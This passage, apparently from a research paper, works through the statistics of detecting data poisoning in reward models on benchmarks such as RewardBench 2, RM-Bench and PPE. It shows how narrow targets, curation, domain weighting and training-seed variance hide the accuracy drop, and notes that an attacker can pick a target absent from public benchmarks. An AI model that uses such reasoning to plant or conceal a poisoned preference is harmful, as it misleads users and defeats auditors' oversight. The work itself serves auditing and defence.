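For natural subjects, the chance of zero coverage depends on how common the subject is and how many items the benchmark has. Let p be the subject's prevalence, meaning the share of items in the slice if the benchmark were endless. One item drawn at random misses the subject with probability 1 − p. If the items are independent, n of them all miss it with probability

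P(no items on the subject) = (1 − p)^n.

RewardBench 2 has n = 1,865 items. A subject with a prevalence of 0.1% has about a 15% probability of being absent from the benchmark, and one with a prevalence of 0.01% has an 83% probability. The subject in the running example is fairly common, with a prevalence of 0.8%, so its probability of being absent is below one in a million.

| Benchmark | Items (n) | No items if p = 0.1% | No items if p = 0.03% | No items if p = 0.01% | 3/n |
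|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 27% | 67% | 88% | 0.23% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 15% | 57% | 83% | 0.16% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 5% | 41% | 74% | 0.10% |
| PPE, human preferences | 16,038 | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 20% | 0.02% |

A benchmark can contain items on the attacker's target but too few to reveal the corruption. At a prevalence of 0.1%, RewardBench 2 would contain 1.9 relevant items on average, with an 88% chance of three or fewer. If the corruption reversed three correct rankings, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points.

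An auditor can also run the calculation backwards. Say a search finds no items on the subject. How common could the subject still be? The usual answer is the largest prevalence at which an empty search would still happen 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table gives the result for each benchmark. For RewardBench 2, if a search finds no items on the subject, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the subject's prevalence is below 0.16%. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, a subject just under that limit would come up about 1,600 times a day.

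By the same rule, a benchmark needs 3/p items for a 95% chance of including a subject at least once, where p is the subject's prevalence. For a prevalence of 0.01%, that is 30,000 items, nearly twice as many as the largest benchmark in the table.

### Why curated prompts break the calculation

The formula treats benchmark items as random draws from the conversations the auditor cares about, but no benchmark is built that way. Malik and colleagues used software to rate the quality of the prompts and sort them by topic, inspected them by hand, and checked them for overlap with twenty existing evaluations. That produced about 3,000 candidates, which further checks reduced to 1,865. An upper limit of 0.16% therefore applies to prompts that would have passed the same filters, and it provides little evidence about what users ask.

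Some of these filters probably remove the subjects an attacker would choose. Malik and colleagues left CoCoNot's category of subjective matters and three others out of the Safety domain because people disagree about how a model should behave there. An attacker who wants to push a political opinion would target the subjective prompts. In the Factuality domain, they discarded about 30% of items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which response was accurate, and such disagreement is likely to be more common on disputed subjects than on settled ones. *RMGAP* removes all prompts that are not in English, so it would miss a corruption that acts only on Spanish prompts, even if many of the product's users write in Spanish.

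Curation can also raise coverage. RewardBench has as many items in Go and Rust as in Python because its builders used the same set of exercises for each language. The 490 items that call for a refusal make up 16% of the benchmark, probably a far larger share than in everyday use. Attacks on subjects that builders worry about, such as dangerous requests, therefore tend to touch many items. The personal questions that Ma and colleagues collected on society and culture may also raise coverage of political causes, though nobody seems to have counted how many items touch them.

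The random-sampling assumption fails most seriously when the attacker chooses a target after seeing the benchmarks. Benchmarks are published, so an attacker can search them as easily as an auditor can. If five brands would serve the purpose equally well, the attacker can pick the one that appears in none of the standard benchmarks. Coverage is then zero, and the 15% and 83% in the table no longer apply, because they assume the attacker didn't search the benchmarks. An auditor can respond by writing new items about likely targets and keeping them private.

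### What domain averages do to the drop

So far, every item has had equal weight. The RewardBench 2 leaderboard instead gives its six domains equal weight, so which domains contain the target's items matters as much as how many of those items there are.

In the running example, 0.8% coverage gives about 15 target items in RewardBench 2, and a 50-point swing changes 7.5 rankings on average. If every item has equal weight, overall accuracy drops by 0.4 points. If all 15 items are in Precise Instruction Following, accuracy in that domain drops by 4.7 points (7.5/160), and the headline score drops by a sixth of that, about 0.8 points. If they are all in Focus, accuracy in that domain drops by 1.5 points and the headline score by 0.25.

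| Domain holding all 15 target items | Share of all items | Drop in six-domain average | Drop in five-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | 8.6% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Math | 9.8% | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Safety | 24.1% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Factuality | 25.5% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Focus | 26.5% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If the target appears in the same share of items in every domain, each domain's score falls by 0.4 points, and so does the average. A company or a political cause would more probably appear in Factuality and Focus, which contain general user questions. These are the two largest domains, so averaging across domains is likely to shrink the drop from an attack on a brand. A target in a small domain changes the average more, but small domains also have noisier scores.

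The table leaves out Ties because Malik and colleagues score it differently. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. Part of the model's mark depends on scoring all of them above the wrong ones, and part on keeping the spread among the correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong. The second part could reveal corruption that ordinary accuracy misses. If a prompt asked for a soft drink, a model poisoned in favour of Coca Cola might score it far above Pepsi and lose marks, even if it scored every wrong answer below both. With only 102 prompts, however, Ties is unlikely to include any given brand.

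RewardBench weights its items, and there are two versions of the weights. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) computes the headline score as the mean of the four section scores, after raising the weight of the mathematics items so that mathematics and code each supply half of the Reasoning score. Python is one of six languages in the code half, so it determines 1/48 of the headline score, or 2.1%, although it has 5.5% of the items. The attack on Python that lowers overall accuracy by 2.7 points lowers this score by only 1.0. The running example would have about 24 target items in RewardBench, of which 12 change. If they are all in Chat, the headline score falls by 0.84 points, and if they are all code, it falls by 0.15.

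The original RewardBench scoring by Lambert and colleagues adds a fifth section, at half weight, made up of four older test sets with 17,154 pairs in total. These sets are the best place in RewardBench to look for rare subjects because they include thousands of ordinary conversations and Reddit posts. If a subject appears in 0.01% of pairs, including these sets lowers the probability that the benchmark has no pairs on it from 74% to about 13%. But the largest set, with 9,000 pairs of summaries, supplies only 1/36 of the headline score. One of its pairs moves that score about 1/200 as far as one item in Chat, so a corruption that shows up there barely affects the score.

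These choices can change a score by more than an attack does. ArmoRM scores 89.0 on RewardBench with the older test sets and 90.8 without them. On RewardBench 2, both Yue and colleagues and *EnGRICH* (2026) report the average of five domains, leaving out Ties. Malik and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores 76.1 averaged over all six domains and 73.6 averaged over the five without Ties. Its accuracy is 79.8% when every item outside Ties has equal weight. The model's rankings are the same in all three cases. An auditor therefore has to check that a published score uses the same average as well as the same labels.

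Setting items aside changes the weights again. Yue and colleagues used 100 cases from each domain to develop their method and tested on the rest, which left 60 items in Precise Instruction Following. One changed ranking among those 60 moves their five-domain average by a third of a point, nearly as much as the whole attack does in the running example.

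## How many items are needed to detect the drop

The number of items an auditor needs to detect the 0.4-point drop in the running example depends on what the auditor can compare. If the two models are scored on separate sets of items, the auditor needs about 185,000 items per model. If both models rank the same items and disagree on a tenth of them, about 49,000 are enough. In the ideal case where the poison is the only difference between the models, about 2,000 would be enough, slightly more than the 1,865 in RewardBench 2.

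These figures assume a 5% false alarm rate, 80% power and correct labels. With label errors, every figure would be higher.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Give each item a score of 1 if the model ranks it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so that accuracy is the mean of these scores. If the true accuracy is p, one item's score lies 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance from the mean, called the variance, is

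p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At 75% accuracy this is 0.1875. Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one. On the 1,000 items of the running example it is 1.4 points, so about 95% of measured scores fall within 2.7 points (1.96 standard errors) of the truth. The drop of 0.4 points is less than a third of one standard error. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

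Published intervals for reward models are about this wide. Ma and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for six reward models on Personalized RewardBench, using the Wilson method, a variant of the calculation above that stays accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. InternLM2-7B ranks 75.2% of the 1,074 society and culture pairs correctly, with an interval from 72.5% to 77.7%. The intervals for the other models and subjects extend up to about three points either way.

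Ma and colleagues then used those intervals to judge a change in accuracy. They had a language model paraphrase every response and scored the new versions, to check that the reward models weren't relying on quirks of style. Accuracy averaged over the three subject areas moved by up to 2.1 points, which they call statistically flat because it falls within the intervals. By that standard, a drop five times as large as the one in the running example would count as no change. The standard is too lenient because the intervals describe single subject areas, and the interval for an average over all 2,830 pairs is narrower, at about 1.8 points either way. Since the same models scored both versions, a test of the item-by-item differences would also have been more appropriate.

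### Comparing scores from separate items

Suppose the auditor has one score for a baseline model and another for the suspect model, each measured on its own random set of items. Both scores contain sampling error, and because the errors are independent, their variances add. With n items per model, the standard error of the gap between the scores is

SE of the gap = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n),

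where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies.

A test with a 5% false alarm rate reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors in either direction. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed quantity lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. The smallest gap the test reliably detects, δ, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing the two numbers as z_α/2 and z_β and solving for n gives

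n per model = (z_α/2 + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

At these error rates the first factor is 7.85. For the running example,

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1895) / 0.004² ≈ 185,000.

That is more pairs than HH-RLHF contains, and the auditor needs that many for each model. Detecting a drop of one point, from 75% to 74%, still takes about 30,000 pairs per model.

The same formula gives the smallest difference an auditor can detect with a given number of items. For two scores near 75%, that difference is about 4.0 points with 1,865 items per score, 3.1 points with RewardBench's 2,985 items, and 1.4 points with the 16,038 human-preference pairs in PPE.

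If two models' true accuracies differ by 0.4 points and each is evaluated on a separate sample the size of RewardBench 2, the test finds a significant difference about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the models were equally good. The few significant results would also be misleading, because an observed gap must reach about 2.8 points to be significant, seven times the true drop, and about one significant result in five would show the corrupted model ahead. Card and colleagues warn about errors of both size and sign in any underpowered comparison.

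When the baseline is a published score, its sampling error limits how small a drop an auditor can detect, however many items the auditor runs on the suspect model. If the published score is 75% accuracy on 2,985 items, its standard error is 0.8 points, so the auditor cannot reliably detect a drop smaller than 2.2 points (2.80 × 0.8).

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, and that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes two orders of magnitude more. The factor of 100 is the square of the tenfold difference between the gaps. It probably overstates the increase, because scores near 98% vary much less from sample to sample than scores near 80%. The formula for accuracies measured on separate items gives about 25,000 and 300,000 items, a factor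 of 12. If a reward model's accuracy stays near 75%, the variation stays about the same, so detecting a gap one tenth the size does take about 100 times as many items.

### The extra noise in a domain average

The calculation so far gives every item equal weight. The RewardBench 2 leaderboard averages six domain scores, so its variance is

(1/36) × the sum over domains of p(1 − p) / (number of items in the domain).

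The three smallest domains hold only 24% of the items but make up half of the average. If the model is equally accurate in every domain, and each item in Ties counts as right or wrong, this uneven weighting makes the standard error about 20% larger than that of a simple mean. The 1,865 items then carry as much information as about 1,290 equally weighted ones, and the smallest detectable difference between two separate scores rises from 4.0 to 4.8 points.

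The average can be a better detector despite its larger standard error. If all the target items are in Precise Instruction Following, the drop nearly doubles while the standard error grows by only a fifth. If they are all in Focus, the drop shrinks and the standard error still grows. In both cases the drop is far below 4.8 points.

### Comparing two models on the same items

An auditor who can run both models should test them on the same items. The models will agree on most of them, so the evidence about which model is better comes only from the discordant items, those that one model ranks correctly and the other doesn't.

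To see how much this helps, subtract the suspect model's score on each item from the baseline's. The result is +1 if only the baseline is right, −1 if only the suspect is right, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the drop, δ. Let ψ be the discordant share, the proportion of items on which the result is not zero. Since +1 and −1 both have a square of 1, the variance is ψ − δ². For small drops δ² is negligible, and the same reasoning as before gives

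n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² ψ / δ².

With ψ = 10%, the running example needs 7.85 × 0.1 / 0.004² ≈ 49,000 items, a little over a quarter of the earlier figure. Fewer items are needed only because the two models share many of their mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, two models that are each right 75% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of items, and the formula would give 184,000 items, almost the same as for separate item sets.

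The usual test for such data is McNemar's. Let L be the number of items that only the baseline ranks correctly and G the number that only the suspect ranks correctly. The test statistic, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set it out, is

z = (L − G) / √(L + G).

If the two models have the same true accuracy, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The typical gap between heads and tails is the square root of the number of tosses, so z measures how unusual the observed gap is. The difference is statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

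In the running example with ψ = 10%, 5.2% of items are losses for the suspect model and 4.8% are gains. On 49,000 items, that gives 2,548 losses and 2,352 gains, a gap of 196 among 4,900 discordant items, so z = 196 / √4,900 = 2.8. On the original 1,000 items, there would be 52 losses and 48 gains, so z = 0.4. A fair coin tossed 100 times would give a split at least that uneven about three times in four.

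Card and colleagues simulate a similar case in which two models agree on 90% of items and one is 2 points more accurate. A test with 500 items has a power of about 25%, and statistically significant differences overstate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the overstatement falls to a factor of 1.1. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 items would be enough.

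They also calculated how much pairing would help on nine well-known language-understanding datasets. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best model at the time scored 91.6% on 9,796 items. The smallest detectable improvement on that score was 1.08 points with separate items and 0.67 points with shared ones. Detecting a 0.67-point improvement with separate items would take 2.6 times as many items. Even with pairing, QQP, a collection of 390,965 pairs of questions, was the only one of the nine that could have detected a difference of 0.4 points.

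The 10% discordant share is a round number, and the real share depends on the two models. Card and colleagues used ten strong models on similar datasets to fit a formula that predicts how often two models agree from their accuracies. At an accuracy of 75%, it predicts a discordant share of about 15%, which raises the number of items needed in the running example to about 75,000. This estimate is rough because most of their models scored well above 75% and none was a reward model.

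Miller uses the same formula for scores that need not be binary, replacing ψ with the variance of the item-by-item difference. In his example that variance is 1/9, close to the 10% assumed here, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. He calls the parameters fictional but reasonable, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench all have that many. But the gap in the running example is 7.5 times smaller than Miller's, so detecting it with his other parameters would take about 54,500 questions.

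At ψ = 10%, testing both models on the same items lowers the smallest detectable drop to 2.1 points on RewardBench 2, 1.6 on RewardBench and 0.7 on PPE. An auditor who ran both models on all 16,038 PPE pairs would have a 36% chance of detecting a 0.4-point drop.

Benchmark builders could publish such figures. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) do so for MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks on which they compared nine language models. For each benchmark, they averaged the detectable difference across every pair of models. The averages run from 0.7 points, on a benchmark of doctor-patient conversations, to 9.2 points, on one for identifying racial bias in medical answers. None of the 35 could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.4 points.

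### When the poison is the only difference

Suppose the auditor has a clean twin that matches the suspect model in everything except the poisoned preference. The two models then agree on every item outside the target slice. If the corruption only turns right rankings into wrong ones, the suspect model is wrong on every item where the two disagree, and there are four such items in every 1,000.

With so few discordant items, the normal approximation behind McNemar's z becomes unreliable. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares systems for classifying medical papers, switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 20. The exact test uses the coin directly. If the models were equally accurate, the probability that all m discordant items would go against the suspect is (1/2)^m. A test that looks for differences in both directions doubles this:

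| Losses, with no gains | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 3.1% |

The auditor needs at least six losses to get a p-value below 5%. The running example has four, so its result isn't significant, even with both models' rankings on all 1,000 items and no gains to offset the losses.

A benchmark needs to average about 7.9 losses to have an 80% chance of containing at least six, because the number of losses varies from sample to sample. With an average of six, the chance is only 55%. At a loss rate of 0.4%, an average of 7.9 losses takes 7.9 / 0.004 ≈ 2,000 items. On 1,000 items, the chance of at least six losses is 21%.

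The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. In an example from Fagerland and colleagues, doctors assessed 161 cancer patients before and after a further round of therapy. Sixteen patients went from an incomplete to a complete response, and six went the other way. The exact test gives a p-value of 5.3%, just short of significance, while the approximate test gives 3.3%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and here gives 3.5%. In 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0%, against a permitted 5%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. With the mid-p test, five losses and no gains are enough for significance, and the requirement falls to about 1,700 items.

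If the models were identical apart from the poison, a single changed ranking would prove that they differ. The test instead checks whether the suspect model is less accurate on the wider set of items that the benchmark represents.

The 2,000 figure is a lower limit, and most auditors would need many more items. Even a clean twin would disagree with the suspect on some items outside the slice, which makes the drop harder to detect. If the two models disagree on 1% of all items, an auditor needs about 4,900 items, and if they disagree on 5%, about 25,000.

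The corruption itself can also produce gains. In the extreme case from earlier, where a response with the favoured property always wins and the drop is 0.4 points, 10,000 items contain 45 losses and 5 gains. These gains alone raise the number of items needed from about 2,000 to about 2,500.

### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that items are drawn independently, which is not true when items come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. An auditor therefore learns less from ten questions about one passage than from ten questions about ten different passages.

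Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between items in the same group to the ordinary variance. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error for DROP and 1.88 times for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times. The required number of items grows with the square of these ratios, so a comparison on DROP would need about nine times as many questions as the simple formula gives.

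If every group has m items and any two items in a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

RM-Bench makes nine comparisons for each of its 1,327 prompts. If the comparisons within a prompt were uncorrelated, all 11,943 would count as independent items, and the benchmark would detect a difference of about 1.6 points between separate scores at 75% accuracy. If they were perfectly correlated, they would give only as much information as 1,327 independent items, and the detectable difference would be 4.7 points. The actual figure is somewhere between the two, and some correlation is unavoidable because the nine comparisons reuse the same six reward scores. RewardBench has a similar problem in its code items, which repeat the same 164 exercises in six programming languages. If, for illustration, the correlation within an exercise were 0.5, the standard error of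 overall accuracy would be about 35% larger and the detectable difference would rise from 3.1 points to 4.2.

When both models score the same items, the correlation that matters is between their disagreements, and a corruption can create it. Each response in RM-Bench takes part in three comparisons, so a bonus that lifts one wrong response above all three correct ones reverses three rankings. Two such prompts would produce six losses. An exact test that counted comparisons would then report a significant drop from only two independent events, so the auditor should count prompts instead.

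### Testing only for a fall in accuracy

An auditor who expects corruption to lower accuracy can use a one-sided test, which looks only for a drop. The whole 5% false alarm rate then applies to drops, so the threshold falls from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645. The first factor in the formulas becomes (1.645 + 0.84)² ≈ 6.18 instead of 7.85, so the test needs 21% fewer items.

In the running example, the number of items required falls from 185,000 to 146,000 with separate items, and from 49,000 to 39,000 with shared items and ψ = 10%. The 39,000 is still more than twice the number of items in PPE. In the ideal case, five losses become enough for the exact test, so about 1,700 items would do.

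A one-sided test can't detect a rise in accuracy, though, and a corruption that mostly agrees with the benchmark's labels raises accuracy. The auditor also has to choose the direction before seeing the scores, because testing in the direction of whichever model is ahead gives a false alarm rate of 10%. Adding items until the result becomes significant is just as misleading, because anyone who does so will eventually find a significant difference, as Card and colleagues point out.

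Raising the power of the two-sided test from 80% to 90%, so that it misses one real drop in ten instead of one in five, requires a third more items. For separate item sets, the requirement rises to about 248,000 items.

### Required items by coverage and swing

With no off-target change, δ is s × swing, and the formula for shared items becomes

n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² ψ / (s² × swing²).

The number of items therefore grows as 1/s². Halving either the coverage or the swing quadruples the number needed. A subject with an eighth of the coverage needs 64 times as many items.

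The table gives the number of items needed for a model that starts at 75% overall accuracy, using two-sided tests. An 80-point swing is possible only if the model ranked at least 80% of the slice correctly before the corruption.

| Coverage | Swing in points | Drop in points | Separate items, per model | Same items, 10% discordant | Same items, poison the only difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
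| 0.1% | 25 | 0.025 | 47 million | 12.6 million | 32,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 11.8 million | 3.1 million | 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 0.08 | 4.6 million | 1.2 million | 9,900 |
| 0.8% | 25 | 0.2 | 738,000 | 196,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.8% | 50 | 0.4 | 185,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.8% | 80 | 0.64 | 72,000 | 19,000 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 25 | 1.25 | 19,000 | 5,000 | 630 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 4,900 | 1,250 | 320 |
| 5% | 80 | 4.0 | 1,900 | 490 | 200 |

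In the last column, the poison is the only source of disagreement, so ψ shrinks along with the drop and the required number of items grows with 1/s instead of 1/s². Cutting coverage to an eighth therefore requires eight times as many items. The 1/s² growth comes from disagreement on items unrelated to the attack, which stays the same size however narrow the target is.

Most of the items in the table only add that noise. In the running example, about 390 of the 49,000 shared items are on the target, so tests confined to the slice need far fewer items.

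Existing benchmarks are large enough for some of the cases at 5% coverage. An attack on Python code covers 5.5% of RewardBench, and a 50-point swing on those items lowers overall accuracy by 2.7 points. With a discordant share of 10%, detecting this takes about 1,000 shared items, and RewardBench has 2,985. Comparing two scores from separate samples would take about 4,000 items in each. Existing benchmarks are too small for either method to detect an attack on a brand that appears in 0.1% of items, since the same swing would take 3.1 million shared items to detect, nearly 200 times as many as PPE contains.

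## How variation between training runs hides the drop

The item counts above are for testing whether one finished model is more accurate than another, but an auditor usually wants to know whether someone poisoned the training data. If a developer trains a reward model twice on the same clean data, the two models' accuracies often differ by more than the 0.4 points in the running example. To tell poisoning from this variation, an auditor has to repeat the training as well as add items. Given the variation that researchers have measured in reward models, the running example needs about 36 clean runs and 36 poisoned ones.

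### What changes between two runs of one recipe

A recipe fixes the base model, the data and settings such as the learning rate. A random number generator decides the rest, and its starting number, the seed, differs from run to run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that the fine-tuning seed changes the order in which the model sees the training data and the starting values of parameters. In a reward model, the parameters that start at random include the small extra layer that outputs the score. The pretraining seed is also a source of variation, since a different one would have given the base model different starting parameters and a different sample of text.

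Researchers disagree about which source of variation between training runs matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, reviews studies in which data order matters more than starting parameters and others in which fixing the data order makes no difference. Jordan also reviews work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit in the starting parameters makes two runs disagree as much as two unrelated runs do. Jordan reproduced this result, although it depended on the length of training.

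That result suggests an auditor can't get a perfect clean twin by reusing the suspect model's seed. Removing the poisoned pairs changes which pairs the model sees together, and so changes every later step of training. If a single bit is enough to make two runs diverge, the twin will probably differ from the suspect about as much as a run with a new seed would.

### How much reward models vary

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made an early controlled measurement of this variation in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the tasks used preference pairs, one for choosing the better summary of a Reddit post and the other for choosing the more helpful reply in a conversation. The table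 gives the average accuracy of the 25 models on held-out pairs, with the standard deviation between them.

| Parameters in the base model | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |

The six standard deviations average just under 0.6 points, which is larger than a drop of 0.4 points. Eisenstein and colleagues call them small, which is fair if the aim is to show that the models are about equally good. The difference in accuracy between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.6, or 0.85 points, so two clean runs differ by 0.4 points or more about 64% of the time. If an auditor trains one clean model and one poisoned model in the running example, the poisoned one gets the higher score about a third of the time.

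The 0.6 figure probably overstates the variation in audits where every run starts from the same base model, because the 25 models differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. It may understate the variation in audits that use a benchmark, because the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, and benchmark items usually don't.

### Variation that more items remove

Part of the variation comes from individual items. When a reward model scores two responses almost equally, one run may rank them correctly and the next may not. If these changes are independent across items, they mostly cancel, especially on a larger benchmark. The rest of the variation comes from runs that are better or worse on many items at once, and adding items doesn't remove it.

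Jordan gives a formula for the first part. Let ε be the share of runs that get a particular item wrong. If errors are independent, the variance in accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) × the sum over items of ε(1 − ε),

where n is the number of items. An item that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. An item that half the runs get wrong adds the most.

To test whether the formula accounts for all the variation, Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings and different seeds. After 64 passes over the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 the formula predicted. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the formula predicted only 0.22, because some of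 those models really were better than others.

Reward models look more like the short runs, since Malik and colleagues describe a single pass over the data as the accepted practice for training them, though they found that more passes can help. Jordan also names two situations in which runs differ in real quality even after standard training. Training may be unstable, as when developers fine-tune the larger version of the language model BERT, or the test set may differ from the training data. Most reward model benchmarks fit the second description. This evidence is indirect, because image classifiers are very different from reward models, but it suggests that the shared part of the variation is not negligible.

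Under Jordan's formula, two runs disagree on an item with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The variance from independent changes is therefore ψ/(2n), where ψ is the share of items that are discordant between two clean runs, in the sense of the previous section. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of several tasks. Pairs of models disagreed on about 5% of items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where their average accuracy was 85%. They disagreed on 21% of items in WiC, a test of word meanings, where accuracy was 68%. The 10% used earlier is therefore plausible for two runs of one recipe, but a benchmark as hard as the one in the running example could have twice that.

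Suppose two training runs disagree on 10% of items (ψ = 10%), and accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 items has a total standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. Changes that are independent across items account for √(0.1 / 5,970), or 0.41 points. Because variances add, changes shared across items account for 0.44 points. A benchmark of 49,000 items would cut the independent part to 0.10 points but leave the shared part at 0.44.

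### What a significant result means

McNemar's test accounts for the independent changes but not the shared part. With the invented split above, a McNemar test on two clean runs would give a significant difference about 18% of the time on RewardBench, instead of the intended 5%. On 49,000 items, the number that seemed necessary in the running example, it would do so about 66% of the time.

The test is correct in these cases, because the two models do differ in accuracy. The mistake is to attribute the difference to the data when it came from the seed. Adding benchmark items makes this mistake more likely in a comparison of two runs, because it makes such differences easier to detect.

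*Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with three seeds for each of two reward objectives, and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. Every run showed a statistically significant effect compared with its own controls. Under one of the objectives, the effect was +0.05, −0.07 and +0.11 across the three seeds. Someone who trained only one model could therefore have found a significant effect with the wrong sign.

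### How many runs are needed

To compare two datasets, an auditor trains several models on each and compares the average scores. Call each group of models an arm. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the average of R runs has a variance of σ²/R, and the gap between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/R. As with items, a test reliably finds a gap of 2.80 standard errors at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. Solving for R gives

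runs per arm = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ².

With σ = 0.6 points and the 0.4-point drop in the running example,

2 × 7.85 × 0.36 / 0.16 ≈ 35.3,

so the auditor needs 36 clean runs and 36 poisoned ones. A drop of one point needs only 6 of each. All the models take the same benchmark, so the luck of which items it happens to contain affects both arms equally.

This is a normal approximation, which assumes that the averages follow a bell curve and that σ is known. An auditor normally has to estimate σ from the same runs. Using a t-test to account for this adds about one run per arm, which hardly matters at 36 runs per arm but matters more at 6.

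Smaller experiments are unlikely to detect the drop. With five runs per arm, the power is at most 18%, and the smallest drop the auditor can reliably detect is about 1.1 points. With one run per arm, the smallest reliably detectable drop is 2.4 points, even if the auditor already knows σ.

Larger benchmarks help up to a point. The table continues the example in which the shared part is 0.44 points and two clean runs disagree on 10% of items.

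| Items in the benchmark | Independent part | Shared part | Total σ | Runs per arm for a 0.4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,985 (RewardBench) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 36 |
| 16,038 (PPE, human preferences) | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 49,000 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 20 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 19 |

If the shared part were zero, an auditor could make up for fewer training runs by testing on more items. One pair of models tested on 49,000 items would be as informative as 17 pairs tested on RewardBench. With a shared part of 0.44 points, the auditor needs at least 19 runs per arm, however large the benchmark.

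Those runs take a lot of computing time. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train one reward model based on Gemma 2B, a small language model. At that rate, 72 runs would take 153 days on the same four processors. To get an ensemble of ten reward models faster, they partly trained one complete model, froze everything except its output layer, and trained ten such layers in parallel, which took 7 hours.

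The ten models gave quite different scores to the same response. On each of RewardBench's four main sections, the median variance between their scores for the better response was above 3, a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. A response that leads another by 1.7 points has an 85% probability of being preferred. The gap between the better and worse responses also varied substantially from model to model, so the models' scores differ by more than a constant.

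Neither figure gives the σ in the formula, because Banerjee and colleagues measured the spread of the scores, and accuracy changes only when the gap crosses zero. The ten models in their ensemble also share one frozen base, and each has only 2,048 parameters of its own, so ten complete training runs would probably have disagreed more.

### How well σ is known

Measured values of σ vary widely in other kinds of fine-tuning. The following studies each repeated a language model's training and changed only the seed, but none trained a reward model.

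*SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of its average score was 0.8 points, compared with 0.7 for a model trained on worked examples instead of by reinforcement learning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and under about 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models. Larger models may therefore vary less, although among the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained to judge summaries, the smallest varied least.

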